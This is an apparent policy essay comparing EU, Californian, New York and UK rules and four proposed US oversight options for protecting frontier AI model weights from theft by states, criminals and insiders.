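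Before selling a model, companies must report to the AI Office their Security Goal, their measures, how these meet the goal, and how far they match guidance such as RAND's. They must also include any available outside security reviews, subject to confidentiality. The AI Office normally gets the report without redactions, unless a national security law requires them. An American developer whose plan relied on classified briefings might therefore have to withhold its explanation of which attackers it chose to defend against. The reports would also be a valuable target for spies, since together they describe how every signatory protects its weights. And because a report is due only when a model goes on sale, a thief may already have had months to take the model from the lab.

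The experts who led the drafting expected the duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people, which would be more than six per company even with 15 companies. But they worried that the legal threshold, which is based on the computing power used in training, would soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier. That could leave the unit too little time for the few models that a state would most want to steal.

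A model is exempt from the security duties if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption suits most old models, but it should not cover a model that is weaker than open models overall and still better than them at a dangerous skill. The AI Office would need to compare dangerous skills separately to identify such a model.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies more on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". That phrase covers everyone from an intern to an intelligence service, so it doesn't specify how strong an attacker developers should plan for. A developer that publishes a modest plan and follows it could comply. Developers must report certain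 serious incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a spy who quietly copied a model would probably not trigger a report. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, builds on the Californian law and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Britain's approach is voluntary and more generic. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is meant to contribute to a global standard for baseline security requirements. The government justifies a separate code for AI by citing attacks that ordinary software doesn't face in the same way, such as corrupting training data or hiding instructions in text that a model reads.

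### Four ways to organise oversight

Mitch and colleagues set out four options for the United States. Congress could impose binding standards on all developers of high-risk models. The government could instead require security from developers that want to sell to federal agencies. AI companies could form a body that certifies its members, or continue to regulate themselves with more government help. The security and burden ratings below are the study's judgements rather than measurements. The last column follows from the arguments after the table.

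| Option | Who has to comply | Security | Burden | Can it carry a threat-specific standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding government standards | All developers of high-risk models | High | Heavy | Yes, including against states |
| Approval for federal use | Developers that sell to the government | Medium | Moderate | Yes, for models the government buys |
| Industry certification | Companies that join | Medium to low | Light | Partly, mainly against criminals and insiders |
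| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | None | Only where a developer chooses one |

Binding standards best suit a threat-specific programme against states. A regulator could write the threat description with help from intelligence agencies, apply it to every relevant lab and send government testers. Mitch and colleagues sketch a version in which developers of the most powerful models would submit a security plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours and undergo test attacks run by the government. The performance standards would aim for roughly SL3 to SL4, so even "high" security would probably not stop a state's top-priority operation.

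The study proposes to sort models by the computing power used to train them, with the strictest rules above 10²⁶ operations. A regulator can check this figure before training is finished, but the figure becomes a worse guide to danger every year. If the computing power needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a tenth as many in a little over two years, and the new model would fall into a lower tier despite having the same abilities. Growing budgets also push an increasing number of ordinary models above any fixed threshold. The threshold would need regular revision or supplementary tests for dangerous capabilities.

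Fines may be too weak for companies of this size. In the study's example, a critical violation costs $10 million plus $5 million a day, up to a cap such as 2% of annual revenue. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would reach its $400 million cap after 78 days and then pay nothing more for continuing the violation. If fixing the problem would delay a valuable model by six months, the developer might prefer to pay the fine. The proposed power to suspend training or release would probably have more effect, because it removes the advantage of continuing.

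Requiring security from government suppliers would be quicker, since it could use existing purchasing rules. But the study's version bases the security level on how sensitive the government's data and decisions are, which has little to do with the harm a thief could cause with the weights. A model that handled secret intelligence would need SL5, while one that helped with personnel records would need only SL1 to SL3, even if it could also help to design biological weapons. Mitch and colleagues also point out that developers can already offer models through approved government clouds without applying the full set of controls to their development systems. Any rule meant to prevent theft would therefore have to cover the research cluster too, and base the level on the model's capabilities.

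An industry body would know the technology best and could update its standards quickly. It might also persuade security teams to treat the rules as their own instead of merely complying. Its weakness is that members can leave. The card industry's rules work largely because a shop that ignores them may no longer be able to take cards, while an AI developer without a certificate could still sell its model. The electricity industry had a voluntary scheme for years, but some companies did not fully follow it, and the industry's standards body asked Congress for the power to enforce it. An AI body could set useful standards against criminals and dishonest staff, but without access to classified intelligence, defining a state attacker or judging whether a member could stop one would be much harder.

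Under self-regulation, a careful developer can build a strict threat-specific programme today, and briefings, government tests and staff checks would improve it. The developers that most need these services may be the least likely to ask for them. The services are still worth offering because they cost little and can start without a new law, but the company that has to pay for stopping attackers would still decide which ones to stop.
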